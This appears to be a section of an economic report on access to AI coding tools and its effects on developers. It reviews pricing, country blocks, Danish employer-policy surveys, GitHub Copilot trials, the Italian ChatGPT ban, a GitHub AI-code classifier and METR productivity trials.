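An employer recovers the cost of the $200 plan if it saves a US worker about half a working day a month, or an Indian junior more than six days. Because Indian juniors cost less, Indian firms have less reason either to buy them heavy use of agents or to replace them with agents.

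On a lighter model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the fifty-round agent session from the previous section costs about five cents at GitHub's November prices. Forty such sessions a month cost $2, or 0.3 percent of the Indian junior's assumed pay. So price mainly keeps people in poorer countries from using the strongest models and from heavy use.

### Blocked countries and open-weight models

In some countries, developers can't buy certain AI tools even if they can afford them, because the companies don't sell there. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China or Russia. Some governments also restrict foreign technology.

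DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has filled much of this space. Its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on suitable hardware. It also offers a free chatbot that doesn't require a credit card. Microsoft estimated that by late 2025 DeepSeek had 89 percent of the market in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. The figures for China and Russia are uncertain because Microsoft has only partial data from China and little from Russia. People in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, helped by partnerships with firms such as Huawei.

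AI use can rise quickly when a free, unblocked tool appears, as it did in China after DeepSeek launched its model in January 2025. In the following months, the share of working-age people in China who used AI rose from 8 to 20 percent, while the US share stayed at around 25 percent. Incomes in China can't have changed enough in that time to explain the increase.

Whether open-weight models are good enough for a new developer depends on the task. According to Microsoft, DeepSeek's flagship model competed with the top US systems when it came out. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest closed ones. This gap hardly matters for programming exercises, since models from a year or two ago could already solve most of them. It matters more for long agent tasks, where weaker models fail more often.

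Open-weight models are free to download but cost money to run. The large ones need servers that few individuals own, so most learners have to use a version that someone else hosts. A free chatbot doesn't replace a coding agent. To get an agent, a student has to connect a hosted model to a separate agent program and pay for the tokens. That can be cheap, but it takes technical knowledge that beginners often lack.

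The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt affordable, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs instead of building frontier models. Small AI may suit a clinic or a farm better than a developer seeking foreign clients, because those clients may expect experience with the tools their own staff use.

DeepSeek's popularity is weak evidence of its quality, because many of its users had few alternatives. Hardly anyone adopted it in Israel and South Korea, where people already had tools that met their needs.

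## Employers' rules and training: surveys of Danish workers

Even where AI tools are available and affordable, an employer can forbid them, tolerate them, or pay for them and train staff to use them. The fullest evidence on how much that choice matters comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed workers in late 2023 and late 2024 and linked the answers to government records of pay, hours and jobs. Their studies cover AI use and pay among people who already have work and, to a lesser extent, hiring.

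### How the surveys worked

Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, sent survey invitations through a digital mailbox that reaches every Dane. It invited workers in eleven occupations where ChatGPT could halve the time needed for at least one task, including software developers, IT support staff, accountants, journalists, lawyers and teachers. In 2023 it invited about 100,000 people, of whom 29 percent responded and 18 percent finished the questionnaire. In 2024 it invited 115,000, of whom 26 percent responded and 22 percent finished. Official records list about 2,800 of those who finished in 2024 as software developers.

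Most people ignored the invitation, so the respondents could be mainly AI enthusiasts. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 Danish kroner. In 2023 the largest prize raised the share who finished from 16 to 20 percent, but all the prize groups reported nearly the same use of ChatGPT. People who are more willing to answer therefore don't seem more likely to use AI, although people who would ignore any prize could still differ.

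The 2023 survey asked about ChatGPT and the 2024 survey about AI chatbots in general. Both took place before coding agents became common.

### Who used ChatGPT in its first year

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, reported that 41 percent of workers in the eleven occupations had used ChatGPT for work by the end of 2023. The share ranged from 65 percent of marketing professionals to 12 percent of financial advisers. In an earlier draft, *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) reported that 79 percent of developers had used the tool at work or outside it, the highest share among the occupations.

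The table shows how many percentage points more or less likely one worker was to have used ChatGPT for work than another in the same occupation. Age, experience (years in the occupation) and earnings come from 2022 records.

| Difference between two workers | Same occupation | Also alike in the other characteristics | Also same workplace and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years older | −7.0 | −6.8 | −4.8 |
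| Ten more years of experience | −13.6 | −6.3 | −2.9 |
| Twice the earnings | +1.5 | +5.7 | +3.3 |
| A woman rather than a man | −15.9 | −13.8 | −11.8 |

Based on the middle column, a 25-year-old in the first year of a job was about 26 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT than a 45-year-old with twenty years' experience. This is an average over all eleven occupations, and the figure for developers may differ, but it suggests that beginners in Danish workplaces were more likely to have used ChatGPT than experienced workers.

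Among people of the same age and experience, however, those who already earned more were more likely to use ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard take this as a sign that the more able workers in each age group took it up first. If so, ChatGPT reached beginners early, but the beginners who most needed help were slower to start using it.

The gender gap is the largest difference, and most of it remains among colleagues who do the same tasks in the same workplace. It may not extend to all programming, since Daniotti and colleagues found no such gap in AI-written code on GitHub.

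### Why workers held back

Many workers expected ChatGPT to save them a lot of time but didn't use it. When Humlum and Vestergaard asked why, 42 percent said they needed training first and 36 percent said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9 percent feared losing their job to the technology or becoming dependent on it.

Developers faced fewer obstacles. Of the developers who expected large time savings, 35 percent named something that kept them from using the tool, compared with 82 percent of financial advisers, who handle sensitive data. Developers seldom said they needed training, while teachers often did.

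The researchers also tested whether not knowing what ChatGPT could do kept people from using it. They showed a random group of respondents expert estimates of the time it could save on their own tasks. The estimates had a lasting effect on what people believed, but two weeks later the group was using ChatGPT no more than before. So telling staff that a tool is useful may achieve little if their employer bans it or they lack training.

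Workers may also say they need training because they would rather not use ChatGPT. It takes little technical skill to start using, and people who had tried it asked for training less often. But 13 percent of workers who had used it and thought it could halve the time for a task still wanted training before using it on the job.

Women expected about the same time savings as men. Women more often named a lack of training as the obstacle, while men more often named employers' restrictions and confidential data.

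### What changed when employers got involved

In the 2024 survey of Danish workers, 43 percent said their employer encouraged them to use AI chatbots, 21 percent said they were allowed to, and 6 percent said their employer banned it. The rest knew of no policy. Thirty percent had taken a course on using chatbots, usually one their employer organised (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*).

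The rules a worker faces depend largely on luck. Younger, more productive and privately owned firms encourage use slightly more often, but firms' recorded characteristics explain only 1.3 percent of the differences within an occupation. Two equally good graduates can take similar jobs at similar firms, one of which pays for a chatbot while the other forbids it. Colleagues gave closely matching answers about the rules, which suggests that firms seldom encourage senior staff to use chatbots while forbidding juniors to do so.

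The next table shows the share of workers who use chatbots, adjusted for occupation, age, gender and experience. It comes from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the latest version of the second study.

| What the employer does | Have used a chatbot at work | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 7% |
| Provides a company chatbot | 57% | 8% |
| Gives training | 69% | 9% |
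| Encourages use | 76% | 18% |
| All three | 93% | 28% |

Encouragement costs next to nothing, but it is associated with more daily use than a course or a company licence is. Part of this may be reverse causation, since firms may encourage chatbots because their staff already like them. The association remained when the researchers compared firms of similar size, age and productivity, workers with similar tasks, and workers whose colleagues reported encouragement. They also cite an experiment by Dillon and colleagues, who offered Microsoft's Copilot assistant to randomly chosen office workers and found that adoption depended heavily on the firm.

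Training without encouragement was associated with more users, but those users were 6.5 points less likely to report that chatbots saved them time. Training may draw in people who have less to gain, which would lower the average. Another possible explanation is that many courses teach staff what they mustn't do. The researchers found that ethics and compliance tasks were especially common among workers who had received training. A developer whose AI training covered only data protection, for example, would not have learned from it how to spot bugs in generated code.

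AI also created new kinds of task for about 8 percent of chatbot users at firms that took no action on AI, and for about 18 percent at firms that took action. Developers mentioned testing generated code for errors and security problems, writing prompts, and giving a coding assistant examples from their own project. Beginners are still developing the judgement needed to check code, so a junior with more AI tools may also need more of a senior colleague's time.

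### The gender gap under encouragement, training and bans

In the 2025 version of the study, where employers didn't encourage chatbots, women were 11.9 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have ever used one. The gap was 5 points where employers encouraged use and 3.6 points where they gave training. The age gap in ever having used a chatbot also shrank by about 40 percent with encouragement, mostly because older workers caught up. Encouragement alone may widen the gender gap in frequent use, while training narrowed the gender gap at every level of use.

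Bans cut use to about a third of its usual level but left about 80 percent of the gender gap in place. If use fell from 47 percent, its level without encouragement, to 16 percent and a gap of 9.5 points remained, about 21 percent of men and 11 percent of women would still use chatbots, assuming equal numbers of each. Men would then be about twice as likely as women to use the tools, and the people still practising would be those most willing to break the rule. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey experiment by Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson in which male Norwegian students were more inclined than female students to keep using ChatGPT when it was forbidden.

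### Pay and hours

To test whether use raises pay, the researchers compared the pay of users and non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Comparing pay only afterward would be misleading. In the 2026 version, users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9 percent more than comparable non-users, and other users about 4 percent more. But if the first group already earned 9 percent more in 2022, the tool added nothing to their pay. The researchers' method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the old gap from the new one to estimate the effect.

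The estimated effect on earnings, wages and hours was about zero. With records up to December 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent in either direction at 95 percent confidence. The 2025 version, with data to June 2024, had put the limit at 1 percent. Daily users, early adopters and people who said they saved more than an hour a day did no better than others. Among users, 97.7 percent said that chatbots hadn't affected their pay.

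The estimate for developers is less precise. The 2025 version generally ruled out effects above 6 percent within a single occupation. Developers whose employers encouraged chatbots reported saving about 7 percent of their working time. If all of that time had turned into pay, the increase should have appeared in the records, but a rise of 2 or 3 percent could have gone undetected.

Small time savings explain part of the result. The average user reported saving 2.8 percent of working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week, and most put that time into other tasks. Judging by workers' answers, only 3 to 7 percent of the value of the saved time was passed on to them as higher pay. At the upper end of that range, a developer who saves 7 percent of the week would earn about half a percent more. Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, and some may be content with easier work at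 the same wage.

This is evidence that unequal use does not quickly lead to unequal pay. In Denmark, the link was mostly that people who already earned more were more likely to use the tools and to have an employer who encouraged their use.

However, this comparison would miss any effect of AI that raised or lowered pay across a whole occupation, because users' and non-users' pay would change together. The researchers think such an effect is unlikely, because 99.5 percent of non-users noticed no effect on their pay and the eleven occupations' share of Denmark's total hours and earnings remained stable at 20 percent. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) compares whole occupations instead and finds that earnings rose in those most exposed to AI. This approach can detect occupation-wide effects, but it can also pick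 up other changes that affected the same occupations.

### Changing jobs and getting a first one

Chatbot use did correlate with one outcome in the records, which was occupational change. By December 2024, users had shifted more of their working time into new occupations than non-users had, by about four full-time jobs per hundred workers. The shift was clearest among people moving into IT support. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 points faster than those of other Danish workers.

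That comparison overstates the benefit of chatbots because it sets users who changed occupation against all workers, including those who stayed put, and people often change occupation because the new one pays better. A fairer test would compare these users with people who changed occupation without using chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that changing occupation could also lead people to use chatbots, since someone in an unfamiliar job has more questions to ask.

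The researchers also looked at workers aged 22 to 25, whose numbers fell in several of the eleven occupations, including software development. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't reduce their share of young workers more than others did, and the estimate rules out a difference larger than a third of a percentage point. Since 43 percent of workplaces encouraged use, chatbots could explain at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 percentage points, of a total fall of about 0.6 points. Something else caused most of the fall, perhaps the economy or firms' decisions to stop hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. In the second case, AI would still be reducing jobs for beginners, but at firms that had not yet adopted it.

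Every respondent had a job in one of the eleven occupations a few months before answering, so the survey left out people still looking for a first job. It can show that a junior who doesn't use AI earns as much as a colleague who does, but not whether applicants without AI experience are hired less often.

### How far the Danish results carry

The pay result is less specific to Denmark than it might seem. Collective agreements cover 81 percent of Danish workers and could hold pay steady whatever a worker produces, but developers mostly negotiate with their own employer, and their pay didn't respond to chatbots either. Hiring and firing are about as easy as in the United States, and Danes had taken up AI at a similar rate to Americans. A 2026 survey of firms by Yotzov and colleagues, which the Danish study cites, found widespread use of generative AI in the United States, Britain, Germany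 and Australia but little perceived effect on employment.

The results on training probably apply less well to other countries. Denmark has a long tradition of adult education, and even there fewer than a third of workers in the most exposed occupations had taken a course on chatbots two years after ChatGPT appeared. In countries where employers train less, more workers are likely to belong to the group in the table's first row, of whom 41 percent had tried a chatbot and 7 percent used one daily. The gaps by gender and age would then probably be closer to the wider ones that the researchers found without encouragement. A lack of training would hurt developers less than teachers or clerks, because developers find it easier to teach themselves.

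The Danes in that first row could start without their employer's help because ChatGPT had a free version. Coding agents make this harder, because few juniors would pay for a professional's level of use themselves. Juniors whose employers merely tolerate agents in 2026 have to pay to learn on them, whereas in 2023 they could learn on a free chatbot.

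## Access given to developers in three companies and withdrawn in Italy

In Denmark, workers largely decided for themselves whether to use chatbots, so users and non-users differ in more than their use of the tool. This problem shrinks when somebody else decides who gets access. In 2022 and 2023, three large companies chose by lottery which developers would get GitHub Copilot first. In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide. Both cases show how a change in access affects developers' output, but not their learning, pay or job prospects.

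### How the companies assigned Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies ran the trials to decide whether to adopt GitHub Copilot and shared the data with the researchers, two of whom work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. The main measure of output is the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that colleagues, often more senior ones, review before accepting.

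| Company | Trial period | Developers | Who got Copilot | Extra pull requests among those who took it up | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | A random half | 27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | A random 61% | 18% | 19 points |
| Unnamed manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | Everyone, in random order | 54% | 43 points |
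| All three | | 4,867 after exclusions | | 26% | 10 points |

The standard error measures how much an estimate could vary by chance. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so the combined gain could be from about 6 to 46 percent. Of the three companies, only Microsoft's result clearly differs from zero.

Developers who sign up for a new tool are probably keener than average and may already have been faster. Offering the tool by lottery spreads keen and reluctant developers across both groups. Before the Microsoft trial, developers who were about to get Copilot completed 0.87 pull requests a week, and the others completed 0.86. If two groups start level and differ only in the offer, any later gap too large to be chance must come from the offer.

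### The effect of an offer

The companies could randomise only who was offered Copilot, and developers were free to decline. Microsoft emailed the chosen developers an invitation to sign up, and 8.5 percent did so in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5 percent. Accenture also held a training session and asked managers to encourage use, and take-up there levelled off at just over 60 percent. Across the trials, 30 to 40 percent of developers never tried Copilot, although it worked inside the editor they already used.

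Comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't gives the effect of access. At Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by an estimated 3.9 percent over the first 29 weeks, with a standard error of 3.8, so the true effect could easily be zero. To estimate the effect on people who took up the offer, the researchers divide this figure by the difference in take-up between the two groups. Their figures imply an average difference of about 18 percentage points over those weeks, which gives an effect of about 22 percent (3.9 / 0.18). This assumes that the emailed offer changed people's output only by getting them to try Copilot. The table's 27 percent estimate covers a longer period and gives more weight to the weeks when take-up differed most.

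Even the combined figure of 26 percent is weak evidence about actual use, because Cui and colleagues count developers as adopters from their first try, even if they gave up a week later. It also applies only to developers whom an invitation could persuade to try the tool. A firm that buys licences and sends one email should expect a gain closer to 4 percent than to 26 in the early months.

Accenture had begun another trial but abandoned it after a layoff affected 42 percent of the participants. A rough estimate from that trial is 39 percent fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers the combined gain from 26 to 21 percent. Evidence on quality is also mixed. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10 percent at Microsoft, but the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17 percent at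 Accenture.

### Newer and longer-serving staff

Only Microsoft supplied hiring dates. Cui and colleagues split Microsoft's developers at the median time with the company, which was between two and four years. The "newer" half therefore includes experienced developers who had recently changed employers.

| | Newer half | Longer-serving half |
|---|---|---|
| Had tried Copilot by the end of the data | 82% | 72% |
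| Effect of the offer on pull requests | +15% | −5% |
| Effect of the offer on commits | +14% | −5% |
| Effect of adoption on pull requests | +39% | +13% |
| Effect of adoption on commits | +27% | +8% |

The offer helped newer staff more, and the gap is too large to be chance. But newer developers were more likely to try Copilot, and they may also have gained more from using it. The last two rows estimate the gain from use alone, and the evidence for a difference there is much weaker. If newer and longer-serving developers had gained the same amount, chance would still produce differences this large more than a fifth of the time. Longer-serving developers were also more likely to stop using Copilot after the first month, which lowers their average.

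The −5 percent is odd because ignoring an email is unlikely to slow anyone down. It may be noise, or senior developers may have spent more time reviewing the extra code from their junior colleagues.

Other ways of dividing the staff give similar results. Adoption raised pull requests by 40 percent among junior developers and 7 percent among senior developers, although the gains in commits were much closer, at 21 and 16 percent. Developers who had produced less before the trial gained somewhat more than those who had produced a lot. They also accepted slightly more of Copilot's suggestions, 25.9 percent against 24.2. None of these differences in gains is statistically reliable, but nearly all point towards the levelling view.

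*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), a far larger study, had similar findings. It used the launch of Copilot as a natural experiment, in which outside events change some people's access to a tool but not others'. The study followed 187,489 developers week by week from July 2022, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2025). Developers with Copilot shifted from managing projects to writing code, worked more independently and spent more time on unfamiliar projects. Less able developers gained more from it.

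Ability and experience are different, since a weak developer may have twenty years of experience. The shift towards independent work could also disadvantage beginners, who may get an answer sooner by asking Copilot instead of a colleague but miss the tacit knowledge that comes with the colleague's reply.

### Four working days without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the model. The service returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses the block to study more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It compares Monday to Thursday before the block with Monday to Thursday after it, ending on Thursday because the next day was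 Good Friday.

Kreitmeir and Raschky use difference-in-differences, as in the Danish pay study, with the other three countries as a guide to what would probably have happened in Italy without the block. This works only if the Easter week would otherwise have affected all four countries in the same way. To test that, they ran the same comparison for the week before Easter 2022, when there was no block, and found almost no effect.

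The study classifies users as less experienced if they opened their GitHub account in 2017 or later, which covers about half the sample. Some of them had therefore used GitHub for six years.

| Effect of the block, in percentage points | Newer accounts | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of productive activity on a given day | +1.9 (from an average of 23.4) | −0.8 (from 22.9), could be chance |
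| Score for accepted pull requests | +1.2 (from 2.6) | −0.3 (from 4.7), could be chance |
| Chance of closing an issue on a given day | −0.2 (from 0.9), could be chance | −0.8 (from 2.0) |

Without ChatGPT, less experienced users were about 8 percent more likely to be active, and project owners accepted more of their code. The result for accepted code is the strongest in the study and remains significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues, which are a project's bug reports and requests. Closing them is fairly routine work that ChatGPT had probably been speeding up. The evidence for the drop in closed issues is weaker because users rarely close them and the estimate is only just significant at a lenient threshold.

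Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT gave beginners wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong. They cite research by Kabir and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT 517 programming questions and found that 52 percent of the answers were incorrect. People shown the answers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. ChatGPT may instead have distracted people. The GitHub data don't include what anyone asked, so we can't use them to tell the two explanations apart.

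They don't show who used ChatGPT either, which makes the size of the effect hard to believe. The 8 percent is an average over all of Italy's newer accounts, including people who had never opened ChatGPT. If one in four had relied on it, those people would have had to become about a third more active within days of losing it. Developers could also still use Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and a jump in searches for VPN services shows that many Italians looked for ways around the block. The effect peaked two days after the block began and then shrank.

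The conclusions also depended on what the researchers measured. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian users published fewer software releases in the first two working days of the block, with the drop concentrated among users with older accounts and those with few followers. The only finding common to both versions is some loss among users with older accounts.

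The Italian result may differ from the company trials because beginners found Copilot's short suggestions easier to judge than ChatGPT's whole answers. But Daniotti and colleagues found that only experienced developers gained from AI-written code on GitHub, so the type of tool can't be the whole explanation.

### More code, slightly more software

All these studies tested early tools, and none of the developers had a coding agent. The developers at Microsoft had an autocomplete program that predated ChatGPT, and the Italians lost access to a chatbot that many programmers would now find primitive.

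In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare three generations of tools: autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that take a task and return a finished pull request. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many people in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

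Commits rose cumulatively by about 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent after adding interactive agents and 180 percent after adding autonomous agents. Releases, the versions of a program that developers publish for others to use, rose by only 30 percent. The table shows what each generation added 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
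| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

Developers often adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy, which could inflate these gains. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular non-AI tool for packaging software, and found 23 percent more commits. Even if that whole increase came from busy periods, most of the gain from agents would remain.

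To explain why so little of the extra code reaches users, Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines what the previous stage produced with human effort, such as assembling and reviewing. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much while human effort stays the same, the next stage produces *G* times as much:

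*G* = (0.75 × *A*^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The researchers chose the numbers in the formula to fit the autocomplete results. If the amount of code doubles, the next stage grows by 43 percent. If the amount of code became unlimited, the next stage would grow by only 59 percent, because people's effort would limit it. Applied to each stage in turn, the formula converts autocomplete's 228 percent increase in lines into increases of 54 percent in files, 30 percent in commits and 9 percent in releases. The measured increases were 51, 36 and 10 percent.

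If review limits output, a beginner with an agent mostly adds to the code that experienced colleagues have to check. That would make experienced colleagues more valuable, as the seniority view predicts, although Demirer and colleagues don't distinguish reviewers by experience. The bottleneck may also move, since newer tools help with later stages. All the adopters in the data had started by the end of 2025, so the results don't cover the models that developers took up in 2026.

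The table compares the least and most active quarters of developers, based on their activity before they adopted a tool. This is the closest split to one by years of experience, which the main results don't include. The figures for extra commits are approximate because each is the average gain multiplied by the average starting level.

| Tool | Least active: commits a week before | Gain | Extra commits a week | Most active: commits a week before | Gain | Extra commits a week |
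|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 0.9 | 85% | 0.8 | 24.4 | 21% | 5 |
| Interactive agents | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 | 20.7 | 62% | 13 |
| Autonomous agents | 0.3 | 105% | 0.3 | 20.2 | 7% | 1.4 |

The least active developers had the largest percentage gains with every tool, but the most active gained far more commits. With interactive agents, the most active added about 13 commits a week and the least active fewer than one. Whether AI narrows the gap between developers therefore depends on the measure. For a beginner building a portfolio, the number of finished pieces probably matters more than the percentage gain.

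Low activity is also a poor stand-in for inexperience. A senior developer who mostly designs systems and reviews code may commit little, while a keen student commits every day. The study also includes only people who had committed code at least 11 weeks before they adopted the tool, so it leaves out anyone who learned to program with an agent from the start. Everyone in the comparison group had joined GitHub before 2020. Beginners tend to become more active as they learn, so comparing them with established developers could overstate the tool's effect on them.

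METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run randomised trials of more recent tools. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covered 246 real tasks that 16 developers did on projects they had worked on for five years on average. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. With AI allowed, tasks took 19 percent longer. The developers had expected to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought they had saved 20 percent. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the same developers and 47 others, covering more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by 18 percent for the returning developers and by 4 percent for the new recruits, but both estimates are uncertain enough that there may have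 been no effect. They probably understate the gain, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30 to 50 percent held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that these answers are too high, and its own staff gave the lowest ones. The developers in the follow-up had a median of ten years' experience, and the new recruits were not beginners, so neither trial shows whether agents speed up people who are just starting out.

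## AI-written code on GitHub: beginners use it more, experienced developers gain more

In a paper published in *Science* in January 2026, Simone Daniotti, Johannes Wachs, Xiangnan Feng and Frank Neffke estimated how much of developers' code AI writes, which the company trials and the Italian block do not show. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to recognise AI-written code, and ran it over six years of public code on GitHub. Their evidence covers use and output, but not learning, hiring or pay.

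### Recognising AI-written code

Developers rarely label AI-written code, so the researchers had to train the classifier on examples whose origin was certain. They used functions, which are self-contained blocks of code that each do one job, such as converting a date.

1. They collected functions that people had written in the programming language Python in 2018, before AI could write usable code. Because coding style changes over time, they added some human-written functions from 2022 and 2024.
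2. They had a language model describe each function in English, including what goes into it and what comes out.
3. They gave the description to a second language model, which wrote a new function without seeing the original.
4. They trained the classifier on the human functions and their machine-made twins. GraphCodeBERT, an existing language model for code, turns each function into a list of numbers that reflects its wording, its comments and how data move through it. From these numbers the classifier estimates the probability that AI wrote the function.

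The twins stop the classifier from relying on subject matter. If all the AI examples had been school exercises and all the human ones had come from real products, the classifier could have scored well just by telling the two apart. Using two models instead of one keeps each twin from following the original too closely. In the 2025 version of the study, Daniotti and colleagues used 4,000 human functions and made the twins with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

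The classifier scored 0.96 on functions it had not seen before, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So, given one human-written function and one AI-written function, it picks out the AI-written one about 96% of the time.

Even a small error rate matters across millions of functions. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10 percent of human code, a country where nobody used AI would seem to use it for a tenth of its code. The researchers therefore adjust the share of functions flagged, *d*, using the rates at which the classifier flags known AI code, *t*, and known human code, *f*:

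AI share = (*d* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

If the detector flags 90 percent of AI-written functions, 10 percent of human-written ones and 33 percent of a country's new code, the estimated AI share of that code is (33 − 10) / (90 − 10), or about 29 percent.

The researchers applied the classifier to 31 million commits, containing 5 million functions, that 160,097 developers made between 2019 and 2024. Of these developers, 100,097 were in the United States. The others came from random samples of 2,000 developers a year in each of China, France, Germany, India and Russia.

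The classifier is somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and on code from real conversations with chatbots. Real code also often mixes AI and human work, so a function that AI drafted and a developer half rewrote could end up in either group.

### AI's share of new code

By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States, up from about 5 percent in 2022. The share was 24 percent in France, 23 percent in Germany, 20 percent in India, 15 percent in Russia and 12 percent in China, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. India started late but caught up quickly from 2023. Russian and Chinese developers faced blocks on AI tools. Many Chinese developers also use another platform, Gitee, so the GitHub sample may not represent them well.

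The United States leads these six countries in AI-written code, although Microsoft ranked it 21st in the world for the share of people who use AI. A country's developers can evidently be far ahead of its general public in adopting AI.

On average, developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for those who had been there longest, but the groups overlap a great deal. In the 2025 version, years on GitHub explained less than 1 percent of the variation in AI use between developers, though part of that variation is measurement noise.

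Women and men used AI equally. The researchers guessed gender from first names, and wrong guesses would make any difference look smaller. But the Danish surveys found a large gender gap, so the difference between the two findings is probably real. Women who publish Python code may be a more self-selected group than women in eleven Danish occupations.

### The same developer, quarter by quarter

Daniotti and colleagues compared each developer with themselves in different quarters and removed changes that affected everyone, because comparing heavy and light AI users would mix the effect of the tool with differences in talent and free time. For example, a developer might make 40 commits in a quarter without AI and 44 in a later quarter in which AI writes 29 percent of the code, a rise of 10 percent. If commits rose by 6 percent across all developers for other reasons, the estimated effect of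 AI is an increase of about 4 percent.

Going from no AI-written code to 29 percent was associated with a 3.6 percent increase in commits. The result was similar for commits that changed several files and for those that added new libraries (packages of ready-made code). The increase was 6.2 percent for experienced developers, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect for early-career developers.

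Both estimates assume that 29 percent of code is AI-written, so the difference between them is in how much developers gain from the same level of use. Beginners may still have gained something. If half the developers counted as experienced, an overall gain of 3.6 percent would imply a gain of roughly 1 percent for the rest.

This result reversed the researchers' earlier reading of the data. In the 2025 version, which didn't report gains by experience, they wrote that beginners' heavier use should narrow the gap in output, other things being equal. After the final version, Wachs said that "the gap is widening, not closing" (Corvinus University of Budapest, *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge*, 2026). So far it has not widened much. If a beginner and an experienced developer had each made 100 commits a quarter without AI, they would now make about 101 and 106, respectively.

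It is also uncertain whether AI caused the extra commits. Developers may use AI more in their busiest quarters, and the method can't correct for that. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers in which the same engineer produced about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks of heaviest AI use. Some of that increase probably reflects busy weeks. Daniotti and colleagues also checked the years before AI coding tools, when any code the classifier flagged was a false positive. Flagged code did not reliably predict higher output in those years. This makes it less likely that the classifier mistakes a productive developer's style for AI, but it doesn't rule out that busy periods explain the extra commits.

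AI use was also associated with more experimentation. Developers at the 29 percent level used 2.7 percent more combinations of libraries that were new to them. For example, a developer who had only drawn charts might add a library for processing text. The result hardly changed when the researchers counted only the 5,000 most common combinations, so AI suggestions of obscure packages can't explain it. Again, only experienced developers showed the gain. Importing a library doesn't mean understanding it, but developers who can enter new fields more easily have more kinds of work to choose from.

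### Who catches the mistakes

Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers understand AI-written code faster and spot its mistakes sooner. They can't test this with GitHub data, because commits don't record how long developers spent reading the code or how much of it they threw away.

Surveys give the idea some support. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professionals who build software by describing what they want to an AI. All three groups held similar views of the code's quality, so the beginners knew it could be wrong. But less experienced people more often asked the AI to try again instead of finding the fault themselves, and they had more trouble understanding the code when it failed. About 45 percent of professionals said they always checked AI code before using it. The only people who said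 they never checked it were non-developers.

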